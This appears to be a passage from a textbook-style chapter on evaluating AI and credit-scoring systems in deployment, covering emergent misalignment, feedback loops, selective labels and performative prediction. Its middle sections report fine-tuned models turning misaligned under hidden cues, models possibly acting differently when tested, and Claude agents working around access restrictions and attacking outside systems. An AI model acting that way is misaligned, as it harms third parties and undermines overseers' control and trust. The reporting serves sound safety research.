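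A bare model's score doesn't set an upper or lower limit on how well a product built on it will do. Claude scored 0.42 with the plain prompt and 2.00 with a better one. This result also contradicts Vishwarupe and colleagues' own suggestion that evidence from a simpler level of testing gives "only an upper bound" for claims about a fuller system, which would mean that a product could never do better than its model did in the simpler test.

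The experiment measured only whether responses contained material that a user could check, such as a stated assumption or a blood test to ask for. The coders did not score whether the answers were right, and no real users took part, so we don't know whether the extra material would have helped anyone catch a mistake. The last prompt also asked for almost exactly what the coders were scoring, so Claude's rise mostly reflects its ability to follow instructions. GPT-4o's failure to improve is more surprising, but it may not be general, because GPT-4o earns full marks under the same kind of prompt in an illustrative conversation that the paper includes from outside the blinded test.

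The coders' agreement was mostly high, but it probably overstates the method's reliability. The reported figures come from the second time they scored the same 180 transcripts, after they had discussed their disagreements and tightened the definitions. The scaffolds were only prompts, without memory, tools or a different interface, and the experiment did not vary C. The experiment is good evidence that S can matter and that its effect can depend on M, but twelve transcripts per figure are too few to show how much S matters in general.

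### Objections to testing whole systems

Defenders of model tests say that nothing else is practical on a large scale. A benchmark uses the same questions for every model, so anyone can repeat the test and compare companies. Tests of deployments cannot offer this if every deployment is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that researchers too often choose what is easy to compare over what they need to know, and propose that testers run every model in the same few standard scaffolds. That would restore much of the comparability, but it would take more work. Their own small experiment needed two people to read 180 transcripts twice. Also, since a scaffold's effect depends on the model, a result from a standard scaffold may not hold in the one a customer builds.

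Companies might also say that they already test their deployed systems through *telemetry*, the automatic records of how people use a product, which cover real users and the real scaffold as no benchmark does. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that clicks, response times and completed tasks show whether a product serves the company, not whether its users can check what they are told. The lender's accounts would likewise record its profit on loans to people like Dev, but not what those borrowers lost. Telemetry covers the right system but often measures the wrong outcomes, which a company could fix by recording different ones. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that standardizing what companies already measure would be a reasonable alternative to new benchmarks.

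A further objection is that the audit's eight dimensions come from research on how people interact with computers. Researchers who study, say, how models cheat on their training objectives would have drawn up a different list and produced a different audit. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede this and say that such an audit would add to theirs. They also point out that helping users check answers is closely related to a central concern of AI safety, which is how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot easily evaluate. The audit's finding is therefore limited to these eight dimensions, but the argument about the two clinics does not depend on any list of dimensions.

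### Tendencies that go with the parameters

Experiments on *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025, show that changing a model's parameters while keeping the prompts the same can greatly change its behavior. Scaffolds and context therefore do not fully determine how a model behaves. Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* language models, meaning that they trained finished models further, on a small set of examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and gave no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned models went on to praise Nazis, give false answers to factual questions and offer dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and did not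 appear when the training examples contained secure code.

Betley and colleagues changed M in the formula and kept S and C the same, so the change in behaviour must have come from M. The change also appeared across a wide range of subjects, as one would expect if a model's alignment, or lack of it, persists from one use to the next.

Later work has repeated the result in other models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests four models, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba's Qwen series. It compares the original version of each model with one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned in the same way on secure code. Each version answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment. All four models scored lower after training on insecure code.

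The training examples need not involve code. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then took a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty in the original model and added it to the fine-tuned model while it ran. Depending on the method, the honesty score rose to 79.4% or 74.6%, higher than the original model's, and the misalignment rate fell to 24.2% or 20.8%. Changing the model's internal activity undid part of the damage, which supports the view that much of the cause was inside the model.

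Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment that varies from one test question to another. They found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for the training and test prompts, which may help explain how narrow training affects unrelated answers. The model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning also helped predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards, so the variation between questions depends partly on the model.

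### Triggers that ordinary tests miss

Developers who discover this kind of damage can try to repair it by mixing harmless examples into the training data or by training the model on harmless examples afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues tested such repairs and found that the repaired models did well on the usual questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and would have passed a standard test. The researchers then added some feature of the harmful training examples to the questions.

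In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, and it scored the same as the original model on a truthfulness benchmark. But when asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. The table gives the results of this experiment and three others.

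| Model and fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Cue added to the prompt | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, the rest harmless | 0% | the sea or fishing | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, the rest harmless chat | below 0.4% | answer in a code template | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | close to 0% | answer in a code template | 0.41% |
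| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | close to 0% | the answer is for a class | 7.1% |

The last row revises an earlier conclusion. Betley and colleagues had found no broad misalignment after training on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose, and had suggested that a good reason for the request made the training harmless. In GPT-4.1, this training did produce misalignment, but it appeared only when a prompt resembled the training examples. GPT-4o showed almost none, at 0.3%.

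Another repair, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour look appropriate, so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on data that had previously led GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in a particular format. They added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". After training, the behaviour almost disappeared when the model had no system prompt, but it appeared nearly every time when that instruction was the system prompt. It also appeared fairly often when the system prompt told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. Some versions of the method worked better. In a related experiment, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's reduced misaligned answers from 21.6% to 11.6%, and removed them under prompts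 that only resembled the training instruction.

These results are hard to describe without both M and S. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the code template, which served as the cue, and the fine-tuned model gave almost none to ordinary questions without it. The misaligned answers depend on both the fine-tuning and the cue. A model can therefore have a harmful disposition in every product that uses it but display it only in the few that contain the right cue.

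Dubiński and colleagues call their experiments small and artificial. They planted the harmful examples themselves, so they knew which cues to try. Someone testing a commercial model rarely knows what oddities its training data contained, and cannot try every prompt. Accordingly, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment running through its models in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but claims only that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and the report lists among its limitations the possibility that this happens more often than Anthropic believes.

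### The same behaviour on unrelated websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude models took actions on real websites that they should not have taken, while Anthropic was testing them or using them for its own work. In some cases Claude worked around a restriction on access to data, and in others it submitted a sensitive form. The organizations involved were largely unrelated, and some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects.

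The model behaved similarly on different websites, which suggests that the cases shared a cause. The model's training is an obvious candidate, but the cases also shared an operator, and probably many of the same tools and kinds of task. To separate these causes, someone would have to give a different model the same tools and tasks, or give Claude the same tasks with different instructions, and count how often the model stopped at a restriction in each case. A list of incidents doesn't allow that comparison, because it leaves out the times the model stopped.

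A question-only benchmark could not have revealed this behaviour, since it gives the model no website to act on. In *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* ("Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents"), the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer. Good behaviour in conversation had not fully carried over to work with tools. Сизов also reports a remedy that changes S but not M, which was to cut off live internet access for all of Anthropic's internal evaluations until the company was confident that it could control its agents.

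Anthropic had limited an earlier claim in a similar way. In September 2026, after Claude models had attacked outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This claim is about a model in a type of setting, and others can test it by observing the model there.

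### Which claims a model test supports

The table sorts some claims that a lender or an AI company might make after testing a model without the rest of the system.

| Claim | Support from model tests | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Our estimates are accurate for people like those in the hold-out sample." | yes | The test measures exactly this. |
| "Our model never estimates a risk below 1.8%." | yes | It follows from the parameters. |
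| "Under some prompt, this model gives harmful answers." | yes | One such prompt is enough. |
| "Fine-tuning on this data made the model less aligned on these questions." | yes | The prompts stayed the same and only the parameters changed. |
| "The model is aligned across these scaffolds." | conditional | Testers must run the model in each one, with requests like those of real users. |
| "The model rarely gives misaligned answers." | conditional | It holds for prompts like those in the test, and an untested cue may change the result. |
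| "This system prompt makes answers easier to check." | conditional | It holds for the model that the testers used, and may fail with another. |
| "The model stops when it meets a restriction." | conditional | The test must include the same kinds of tools and restrictions as the product. |
| "Every product built on this model will be aligned." | no | The same parameters can behave well in one product and badly in another. |
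| "Doctors will notice when the model is wrong." | no | It depends on what doctors do with the answers. |
| "Borrowers will be no worse off." | no | It depends on the pricing rule and on the borrowers' finances. |
| "The estimates will stay this accurate once we use them." | no | Using the model may change the borrowers whom it scores. |

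## How lending decisions change borrowers and the records about them

A lender tests its model on past borrowers. Once it uses the model, its decisions affect who applies next, how they fare and what the lender learns about them. A *feedback loop* occurs when a model's decisions change the people or data it is later used on. Some loops change borrowers' lives, while others change only the lender's information. A lender that confuses the two may collect better data when it ought to change its prices.

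### Drawing the loop for one deployment

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, borrow a kind of diagram from engineering, in which boxes stand for processes and arrows for what passes between them. For a loan, the boxes come in this order:

1. Some members of the population apply.
2. Each applicant has actual circumstances, such as income, spending and job security.
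3. The lender sees features, which reflect those circumstances imperfectly.
4. The model turns the features into an estimate.
5. The decision rule turns the estimate into a refusal or an offer.
6. The borrower repays or defaults.
7. The features and the outcome join the data for the next retraining.

We can find the loops by drawing an arrow from step 5 to each step in the list that the lender's earlier decisions change. Step 4 never gets an arrow, because it only applies the current formula to whatever features arrive. An arrow to step 6 completes a loop only if someone uses the outcome again, for example in retraining.

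Suppose someone with Carla's record (one late payment and half the credit limit in use) borrows from the invented lender at 12% under the price rule. The borrower then pays one instalment late, and a credit bureau records it. At the next application the log-odds of default are −4 + 2 + 1 = −1, a risk of 27%, and the rate rises to 19.5%. The lender's diagram therefore needs an arrow from the decision to the features, by way of the bureau. Under the cut-off rule the same applicant gets no loan and so cannot repay it late. That removes the arrow, so the lender needs a separate diagram for each rule.

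### Changes to people and changes to records

Pagan and colleagues name five types of feedback loop, each after the step that the decision affects. They checked the list against 24 papers on feedback and found that it covered all the examples.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Lending case |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | who applies | People in a group with many refusals stop applying. |
| Individual | a person's actual circumstances | A car loan lets someone take a better-paid job. |
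| Feature | the recorded facts about a person | Repaying a loan raises the credit score, and defaulting lowers it. |
| Model | which cases enter the training data | The lender records repayment only for people to whom it lent. |
| Outcome | whether the person repays this loan | A high interest rate makes default more likely. |

If the lender and the credit bureau deleted all their files overnight, changes in people would remain, but changes in records would not. A borrower would still have the better job, and the consequences of a default, such as the loss of a car, would remain too. The individual and outcome loops therefore change people. The effects of the model loop would disappear with the files. So would those of the feature loop, although a low score may already have prevented someone from getting other loans. The sampling loop falls between the two groups, because the people who gave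 up applying would still be absent, but their finances need not have changed.

Pagan and colleagues instead group the outcome loop with the feature loop, because both can distort the data a lender uses to judge someone's underlying ability to repay. This grouping is reasonable for correcting a model but misleading for judging the effect on borrowers, because a default caused by a high price is still a real default, and the record of it is accurate.

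All five loops can operate in lending at once, and one loan can set off several. A borrower on a high rate defaults (outcome), and their credit score falls (feature). The lender repossesses their car, and they lose a job that required it (individual). The lender then refuses the borrower's next application and learns nothing more about them (model), and the borrower eventually stops applying (sampling).

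Borrowers can also change their records deliberately, which Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial loop. Someone with Dev's record has used their whole credit limit. If they open a second card with the same limit and leave it unused, they will be using only half of their available credit, and their estimated risk will drop from 27% to 12%, even though their ability to repay hasn't changed.

Feedback can also correct errors. Pagan and colleagues simulated a website that recommended content and at first underestimated one group's interest in an item. The error shrank as the site recorded what these users clicked on. In another simulation, however, users who got no recommendation left the site, and newcomers tended to resemble those who remained. One group fell from 504 of the 1,000 users to 89.

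### A price that helps cause the default

The outcome loop is the easiest one to put into numbers. For a loan of P repaid in n equal monthly instalments at a monthly interest rate r, the instalment is

P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The invented lender charges 8% a year when it estimates a borrower's risk at 4%, and 24% when it estimates the risk at 36%. On a $10,000 loan over 36 months, the monthly payment is about $313 at the lower rate and $392 at the higher one. A borrower labelled high-risk therefore pays about a quarter more each month, or about $2,840 more over the whole loan.

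Suppose the model estimates a 36% risk of default for each of 100 borrowers, whose monthly payment would be $313 at 8% interest or $392 at 24%. Of these borrowers, 20 cannot afford either payment, 16 can afford only the lower one, and 64 can afford both. The lender charges them all 24%, and 36 default, so the estimate is exactly right and the model passes any test of calibration. At 8%, only 20 would have defaulted. The higher rate caused the other 16 defaults, but the lender cannot tell which ones they were, or even that there were any, because it charged everyone with this estimate 24%.

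Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call such a loop self-fulfilling and contrast it with a self-negating one, in which acting on a prediction prevents the predicted outcome. For example, a hospital may give extra care to patients whom a model identifies as likely to return. A lender could similarly spread the same loan over 60 months at 8%, reducing the instalment to about $203. If only 10 of the 100 borrowers then defaulted, the estimate of 36% would look badly wrong, even though the lender had used it to prevent defaults.

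The lender does have a reason to charge these people more, since one in five would default even at 8%. If it could not cover those losses, it might refuse all 100. We would need field evidence to know how many real borrowers are like the 16.

### Repayment seen only for accepted applicants

The cut-off rule leaves the invented lender without repayment records for people like Carla and Dev. This is the problem of *selective labels*. A "label" in machine learning is a recorded outcome, and the labels are selective when outcomes are seen only for some people, such as applicants who were given a loan. The name comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), whose main example is bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. The judges the model is supposed to improve on therefore chose which cases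 have known outcomes, so those cases are not a random sample.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls encountering the problem as a consultant to a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether a model would make better decisions than the loan officers who had handled its past applications. When the model would have refused a loan that the officers had approved, the repayment record showed which decision was right. But applications the officers had refused had no repayment record, so the company couldn't check whether the model would have been right to approve them.

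The most cautious response is to calculate the lowest and highest possible default rates. Suppose a new model would accept 5,000 applicants. The officers accepted 4,000 of them and refused the other 1,000. Of those accepted, 200 defaulted. If all 1,000 refused applicants would have repaid, the new model's default rate is 4%. If none would have, it is 24%. More records of the same kind would not narrow the range, because the officers would go on refusing the same sort of people.

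D'Amour points out that a wrong approval loses the lender money, while a wrong refusal mostly harms the applicant. The lender sees the loss in its accounts but never learns that the refusal was a mistake. A lender that corrects only the mistakes it can see will therefore tend to become stricter.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of missing outcomes. Some exist but are hidden. In an example from Mansouri's *Hidden Tails* (2026), a patient falls ill after leaving hospital and is treated at a different one, which has a record of the illness. Other outcomes occur only if someone makes a particular decision. If a lender refuses an applicant, no repayment record for that loan ever exists. Whether the applicant would have repaid may not even have a single answer, because repayment can depend on the interest rate. The 16 borrowers above would repay at 8% but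 not at 24%.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders had been working on the problem long before 2017, under the name *reject inference*, which means inferring how refused applicants would have repaid. The problem mattered in practice because a model needs examples of bad borrowers, and as Banasik and Crook note in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*, a lender has these only because it accepted some bad borrowers by accident.

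Hand and Henley (1993), in *Can reject inference ever work?*, sort the methods into three classes. Some extend a model of the accepted applicants to the refused ones, some use the distribution of the refused applicants' features, and some add further information. Hand and Henley conclude that the refused applicants' features cannot help without additional assumptions. A lender may know exactly how many people like Dev it refused, but that number is the same whether all or none of them would have repaid.

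Extrapolation is an example of the first class. The lender fits a model to accepted applicants, uses it to label each refused applicant good or bad, and then fits a new model to all applicants. The added labels come from the first model, so they contain no new facts about repayment.

Another common method, re-weighting, groups applicants by their chance of acceptance and counts the accepted ones in each group more heavily to represent those refused. If the lender accepted 80 of the 100 people in a group, each of the 80 counts 1.25 times. This works if accepted and refused people in the same group would repay equally often. It fails if loan officers also refused people for reasons missing from the model's features, such as a court judgment over a debt. It also fails under a strict cut-off, because some groups then contain no accepted applicants to re-weight.

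The lender might also learn from a credit bureau how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. These are real outcomes, but the other lenders may have charged different rates.

Researchers can rarely check any of these methods, because few lenders accept everyone. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) uses data from 1997, when one lender gave credit to nearly all applicants and recorded which ones, about a third, it would normally have refused. A model fitted only to the normally acceptable applicants ranked a bad borrower as riskier than a good one 78.2% of the time, against 78.4% for a model fitted to everyone. Re-weighting lowered the first figure to 77.7%. Missing outcomes did more harm to testing than to fitting. The model fitted to acceptable applicants classified 76.2% of cases correctly in a hold-out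 sample of acceptable applicants, but only 70.8% in a sample of all applicants.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, found a wider gap at Monedo, which made very small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those it had accepted in the normal way. The researchers fitted models to data from the normally accepted loans and tested them on the random ones. Only four of nine methods for taking refused applicants into account during fitting did better overall than ignoring them. The best method, which was the researchers' own, reduced the share of bad loans among accepted applicants only from 23.9% to 22.1%.

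They had more success with testing. Their method keeps the refused applicants in the test sample and draws an outcome for each at random, using the probability from an earlier score, then repeats the draw many times and averages the results. When estimating how often the model would rank a bad borrower as riskier than a good one, tests on accepted applicants alone were off by about 12 percentage points, while this method was off by about one. The method relies on the earlier score being roughly right about people the lender had refused, though in simulations it still did better than leaving them out when the earlier score was poor. Measures of fairness have the same weakness as measures of accuracy, according to research reviewed in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

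The hypothetical lender's hold-out sample also contained only people who had been given a loan, so the new model's good result on that sample might not extend to everyone who applies, even before the model has changed anything.

### Retraining towards the wrong answer

Repeated retraining can make matters worse, because each model determines whose outcomes will be available for fitting the next one. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a small example in which every applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants have a feature x = −1, and the rest have x = 1. The model has one parameter, θ, which can be anything from 0 to a maximum B, and it estimates the probability of repayment as

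1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

The lender accepts anyone whose estimate is at least 50%. The loss for each applicant is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss.

With complete records, the average loss would be 0.9 × log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^−θ). This rises with θ, so the best value is 0. At that value, everyone gets an estimate of 50% and a loan. A higher θ would improve the estimate for one applicant in ten and worsen it for the other nine.

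Suppose the lender starts with any θ above 0. Its estimates for the larger group are below 50%, so it refuses everyone in that group. Its records then contain only people with x = 1, who all repaid. On those records the average loss is log(1 + e^−θ), which falls as θ rises, so retraining moves θ all the way to B. Further retraining leaves it there. The table shows the result if B is 5.

| | Best model (θ = 0) | Model after retraining (θ = 5) |
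|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of repayment, larger group | 50% | 0.7% |
| Estimated chance of repayment, smaller group | 50% | 99.3% |
| Share of applicants accepted | all | one in ten |
| Average loss over accepted applicants | 0.693 | 0.007 |
| Average loss over all applicants | 0.693 | 4.507 |

The model is as wrong as its parameter allows, and it turns away nine in ten of the people who would have repaid. Yet the lender sees an almost perfect model that no longer changes with new data. The population never changed, so the whole failure comes from the model loop.

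The example is deliberately extreme. Its model has no constant term, such as the −4 in the invented lender's formula, so it cannot give everyone a high estimate. The proof shows that retraining on accepted applicants can go this badly wrong, but not how often it goes nearly as wrong for real lenders.

### Worst-case bounds

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy keeps refused applicants in the calculation without guessing their outcomes. For each one, the lender sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of repayment. The expected loss changes in a straight line between these limits, so it is always worst at one end. The lender then chooses the parameters that give the lowest average loss when accepted applicants count at their real outcomes and refused applicants at roughly their worst case. ("Roughly", because the method replaces the larger of the two values with a smooth formula that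 is always a little higher.)

Limits of 0% and 100% on a refused applicant's probability of repayment are always valid. To narrow them, the lender must assume something about how quickly that probability can change between similar applicants. Suppose that people with a score of 60 repay 70% of the time, and that the probability changes by at most 2 percentage points per point of score. Someone with a score of 50 must then have a probability between 50% and 90%. Each accepted applicant implies limits like these for every refused one, and the lender keeps the tightest. As successive models accept different people, the limits can tighten but never loosen.

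Even the widest limits help in the small example. If the lender knows nothing about the larger group and allows any value from 0% to 100%, the method moves θ from 5 to about 0.105, close to the right answer of 0. The average loss over all applicants falls from 4.507 to 0.737. But the estimate for the larger group is then 47%, still below the cut-off, so the lender keeps refusing the same nine people in ten. A model can therefore get close to the right parameters and loss without correcting any of the wrong decisions.

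Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulation that started from the credit scores and repayment rates of Black and white Americans in FICO data. They ran the simulation ten times, each with 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants. The model estimated each applicant's chance of repayment from their credit score and race, and the lender accepted people with an estimate of at least 50%. After each round, credit scores rose for people who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the others, by an amount that depended on the model's estimate. The objective also penalized differences between the two groups' average scores from the model.

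The researchers measured how far each method's parameters ended up from those of the model that retraining would reach with complete records. Under certain conditions, such retraining settles on a *performatively stable* model, which does not change when retrained on the data it produces.

| Method | Treatment of refused applicants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | limits from similar accepted applicants | closest to the target, at a distance of 0.212 |
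| Accepted applicants only | left out | further away |
| Last three rounds of accepted applicants | left out | almost the same as using one round |
| Repeated filling-in | outcomes from the model's current estimates | further away, but with a similar loss when feedback was stronger |
| Doubly robust estimation | predicted outcomes, corrected by the chance of acceptance | never settled, with a very high loss |

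Doubly robust estimation requires every applicant to have some chance of acceptance, but under a strict cut-off, applicants below it have none. The result for three rounds of data suggests that a longer history does not help if it covers the same kind of people.

The distance of 0.212 has no natural unit, and it may exaggerate the practical differences between methods. When the researchers gave their method a limit on the rate of change that was 50% too high or too low, the distance ranged from 0.159 to 0.282, but the average loss was 0.336 every time. In the main test, they gave the method the correct limit, which a real lender with a strict cut-off cannot work out from accepted applicants, because two populations may repay identically above the cut-off and quite differently below it.

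### Lending to some applicants at random

The lender can get some of the missing information by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse. In the earlier example, a new model's default rate was somewhere between 4% and 24%, because nobody knew whether 1,000 refused applicants would have repaid. If the lender had lent to 100 of them, chosen at random, and 30 had defaulted, the rate for all 1,000 would probably be between 21% and 39%, which would put the new model's overall default rate between about 8% and 12%. This estimate needs no assumption about how similar refused applicants are to accepted ones.

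Lenders can also use random loans to set the assumption that worst-case bounds need. Valdrighi and colleagues used 2,000 random acceptances to estimate how quickly repayment can change between similar applicants. Their estimate was 0.287, nearly twice the true value of 0.15. Using it raised the distance to the target from 0.212 to 0.363, still smaller than for any rival method, and raised the average loss by only 0.001. A limited number of random loans can therefore make the bounds credible for all other applicants.

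Few lenders make random loans, partly because they can lose a lot of money on them. To estimate profit, Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 with interest of 17.33%, and in their central case the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes. They took the loan size and interest rate from US figures on small loans, and say that the loan size and the share lost on a default also reflect Monedo's history. Under these assumptions, the lender earns $65 on a repaid loan and loses $155 on a default. It would lose about $80 per loan on a random group in which 66% default, or about $158,000 over 1,967 loans.

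A lender might spend less by choosing which outcomes to reveal. Mansouri ranks cases with hidden outcomes by how much revealing each one would reduce the uncertainty about a model's largest errors, relative to its cost. In experiments that concealed known loan repayments, revealing about 16% of them in this order removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty, compared with 16% when the same number were revealed at random. The calculation depends on a preset limit on how far hidden outcomes can differ from observed ones. For example, if half of the similar accepted applicants repaid, a limit of two on the odds ratio means that between a third and two-thirds of the applicants with hidden outcomes did. The method also assumes that the outcomes already exist and can be looked up, but a lender usually has to make a loan to find out whether it will be repaid.

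Random loans can harm borrowers as well as the lender. In the invented example, each person with Dev's record who defaulted ended up $6,000 worse off, and random loans would expose more people to that loss, including some the lender expects to default. Those who repaid would get a loan they could not otherwise have had. Without random loans, applicants who would have repaid are refused, and this continues for as long as the lender has no reason to change its mind about people like them.

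Gentler loan terms would protect the people in the experiment but would also change what it measures. If the lender promises to forgive the debt of anyone who struggles, it learns only how people repay under that promise. Similarly, granting loans at random at 24% interest shows only how people repay at that rate. To find out how many defaults the rate itself caused, the lender would also have to vary the rate at random.

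## Scoring a model on the population it produces

Using a model can change how people repay, so a lender needs to know the model's risk on the borrowers it will have afterwards, as well as on those in its hold-out sample. Perdomo and colleagues defined the risk on those later borrowers.

### Risk when the distribution depends on the model

Their starting point is the *distribution map*, the rule giving the distribution that results from deploying each possible model. They write D(θ) for the distribution that follows from using the model with parameters θ. The *performative risk* of a model is its risk on the distribution that its own deployment produces:

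PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)) = the average of ℓ(θ; z) when z comes from D(θ)

The parameters θ now appear in both places, so changing them changes the lender's estimates and also the people those estimates are about.

A *performatively stable* model, which retraining on its own data leaves unchanged, is a θ_PS for which

θ_PS = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ_PS))

The distribution stays fixed here while θ varies. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, so that the distribution changes along with θ:

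θ_PO = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ))

A lender can check stability from its own records, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out. It collects data while the model is in use, retrains, and sees whether the new model does any better on those data. It can't check optimality this way, because it has no data on the population a different model would have produced.

The notation shows only θ, but the map also depends on the lender's decision rule and borrowers. So "this model is stable" is an incomplete claim without the decision rule, just as "this model is aligned" was.

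### An example with two groups of borrowers

Perdomo and colleagues explain the definitions with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. It can also describe a lender with two groups of borrowers. People with a stronger credit record have the feature X = 1, people with a weaker one have X = −1, and the outcome Y = 1 means that a borrower repays. The model has one parameter and estimates the chance of repayment as

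½ + θX

The true chance is

½ + μX + εθX

Here μ is the effect of the borrower's record, and ε is the strength of the feedback. A high estimate gets a borrower better terms, which make repayment easier, while a low estimate does the opposite. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. Before the lender uses the model there is no feedback, which is the same as θ = 0, so the two groups repay 70% and 30% of the time.

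Ordinary training on those data gives θ = 0.20, so the model estimates repayment rates of 70% and 30%, which match the data exactly. But once the lender acts on these estimates, the rates become 74% and 26%. The table compares this model with the stable and optimal ones.

| Model | θ | Estimate for weaker group | Weaker group's actual repayment | Risk on data from before deployment | Performative risk |
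|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 30% | 26% | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 0.2125 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 16.7% | 23.3% | 0.228 | 0.183 |

Of the three models, the ordinarily trained one scores best on the old data and the optimal one scores worst. The order reverses when each model is scored on the data it produces, so a hold-out test would rank them backwards.

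The reason is in the formula for squared loss. If a group's true chance of repayment is p and the estimate is q, the average loss is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even when the estimate is right, and it is largest when p is ½. The second term is the penalty for a wrong estimate. Substituting the formulas for the estimate and the true chance gives a performative risk of ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333.

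The "optimal" model's estimates are wrong by 6.7 percentage points for both groups. Deploying it offsets this error by pushing the groups' chances of repaying further apart, to 76.7% and 23.3%, where outcomes are easier to predict. The weaker group's chance was 30% before deployment, and its fall improves the model's accuracy.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two routes to a low performative risk. If φ is the model in use now, the performative risk of a new model θ is

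PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

They call reducing the first part *learning*, which means fitting the population as it is. Reducing the part in brackets is *steering*, which means moving the population to where the model does better. Starting from no feedback, ordinary training scores 0.210 on learning and gains 0.016 from steering. The optimal model does worse on learning, at 0.228, but gains 0.044 from steering. Performative risk adds the two parts, so a lender minimizing it would have a reason to steer, whether or not steering is good for the borrowers.

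The feedback can also work the other way. If the lender gave extra help to people with low estimates, ε might be −0.2. The stable θ would then be 0.167, and the weaker group would repay 33.3% of the time. The optimal θ would be 0.143, with repayment at 32.9%. Help makes the weaker group's outcomes harder to predict, so the optimal model gives the group a higher estimate, and the lender helps it slightly less.

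### Following the retraining

In the example with ε = 0.2, retraining finds the θ that fits the latest data, which is always μ + ε × (the previous θ). Starting from no feedback, the lender's successive models are

0, 0.20, 0.24, 0.248, 0.2496, …

Each retraining cuts the remaining distance to 0.25 by four-fifths. Retraining moves the lender toward the stable model because every round treats the latest population as fixed. If a lender started with the optimal model, the first retraining would move θ from 0.333 to 0.267.

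The lender can find the stable model without waiting for the sequence to settle. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the strength of the feedback when it has this simple linear form. The first round raised θ by 0.20 and the second by 0.04. The ratio 0.04/0.20 = 0.2 is ε, so the stable model is 0.20/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. The same two numbers also give the optimal model here, but only because we know the formula for the borrowers' response.

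### Why weak feedback lets retraining settle

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles in a much wider class of cases. Their theorem uses three constants.

- **ε**, the sensitivity of the distribution map, limits how far the distribution moves when the parameters change by one unit. The distance between distributions is the *earth mover's distance*: the least work, in amount moved times distance, that would turn one into the other.
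- **γ** describes how sharply the loss curves upwards on either side of its minimum. At a distance d from the minimum, the slope is at least γd. A loss with a positive γ is called *strongly convex*.
- **β** limits how much the slope of the loss, as θ varies, can change when one data point moves by one unit.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. After k rounds, the retrained model's distance from the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the starting distance.

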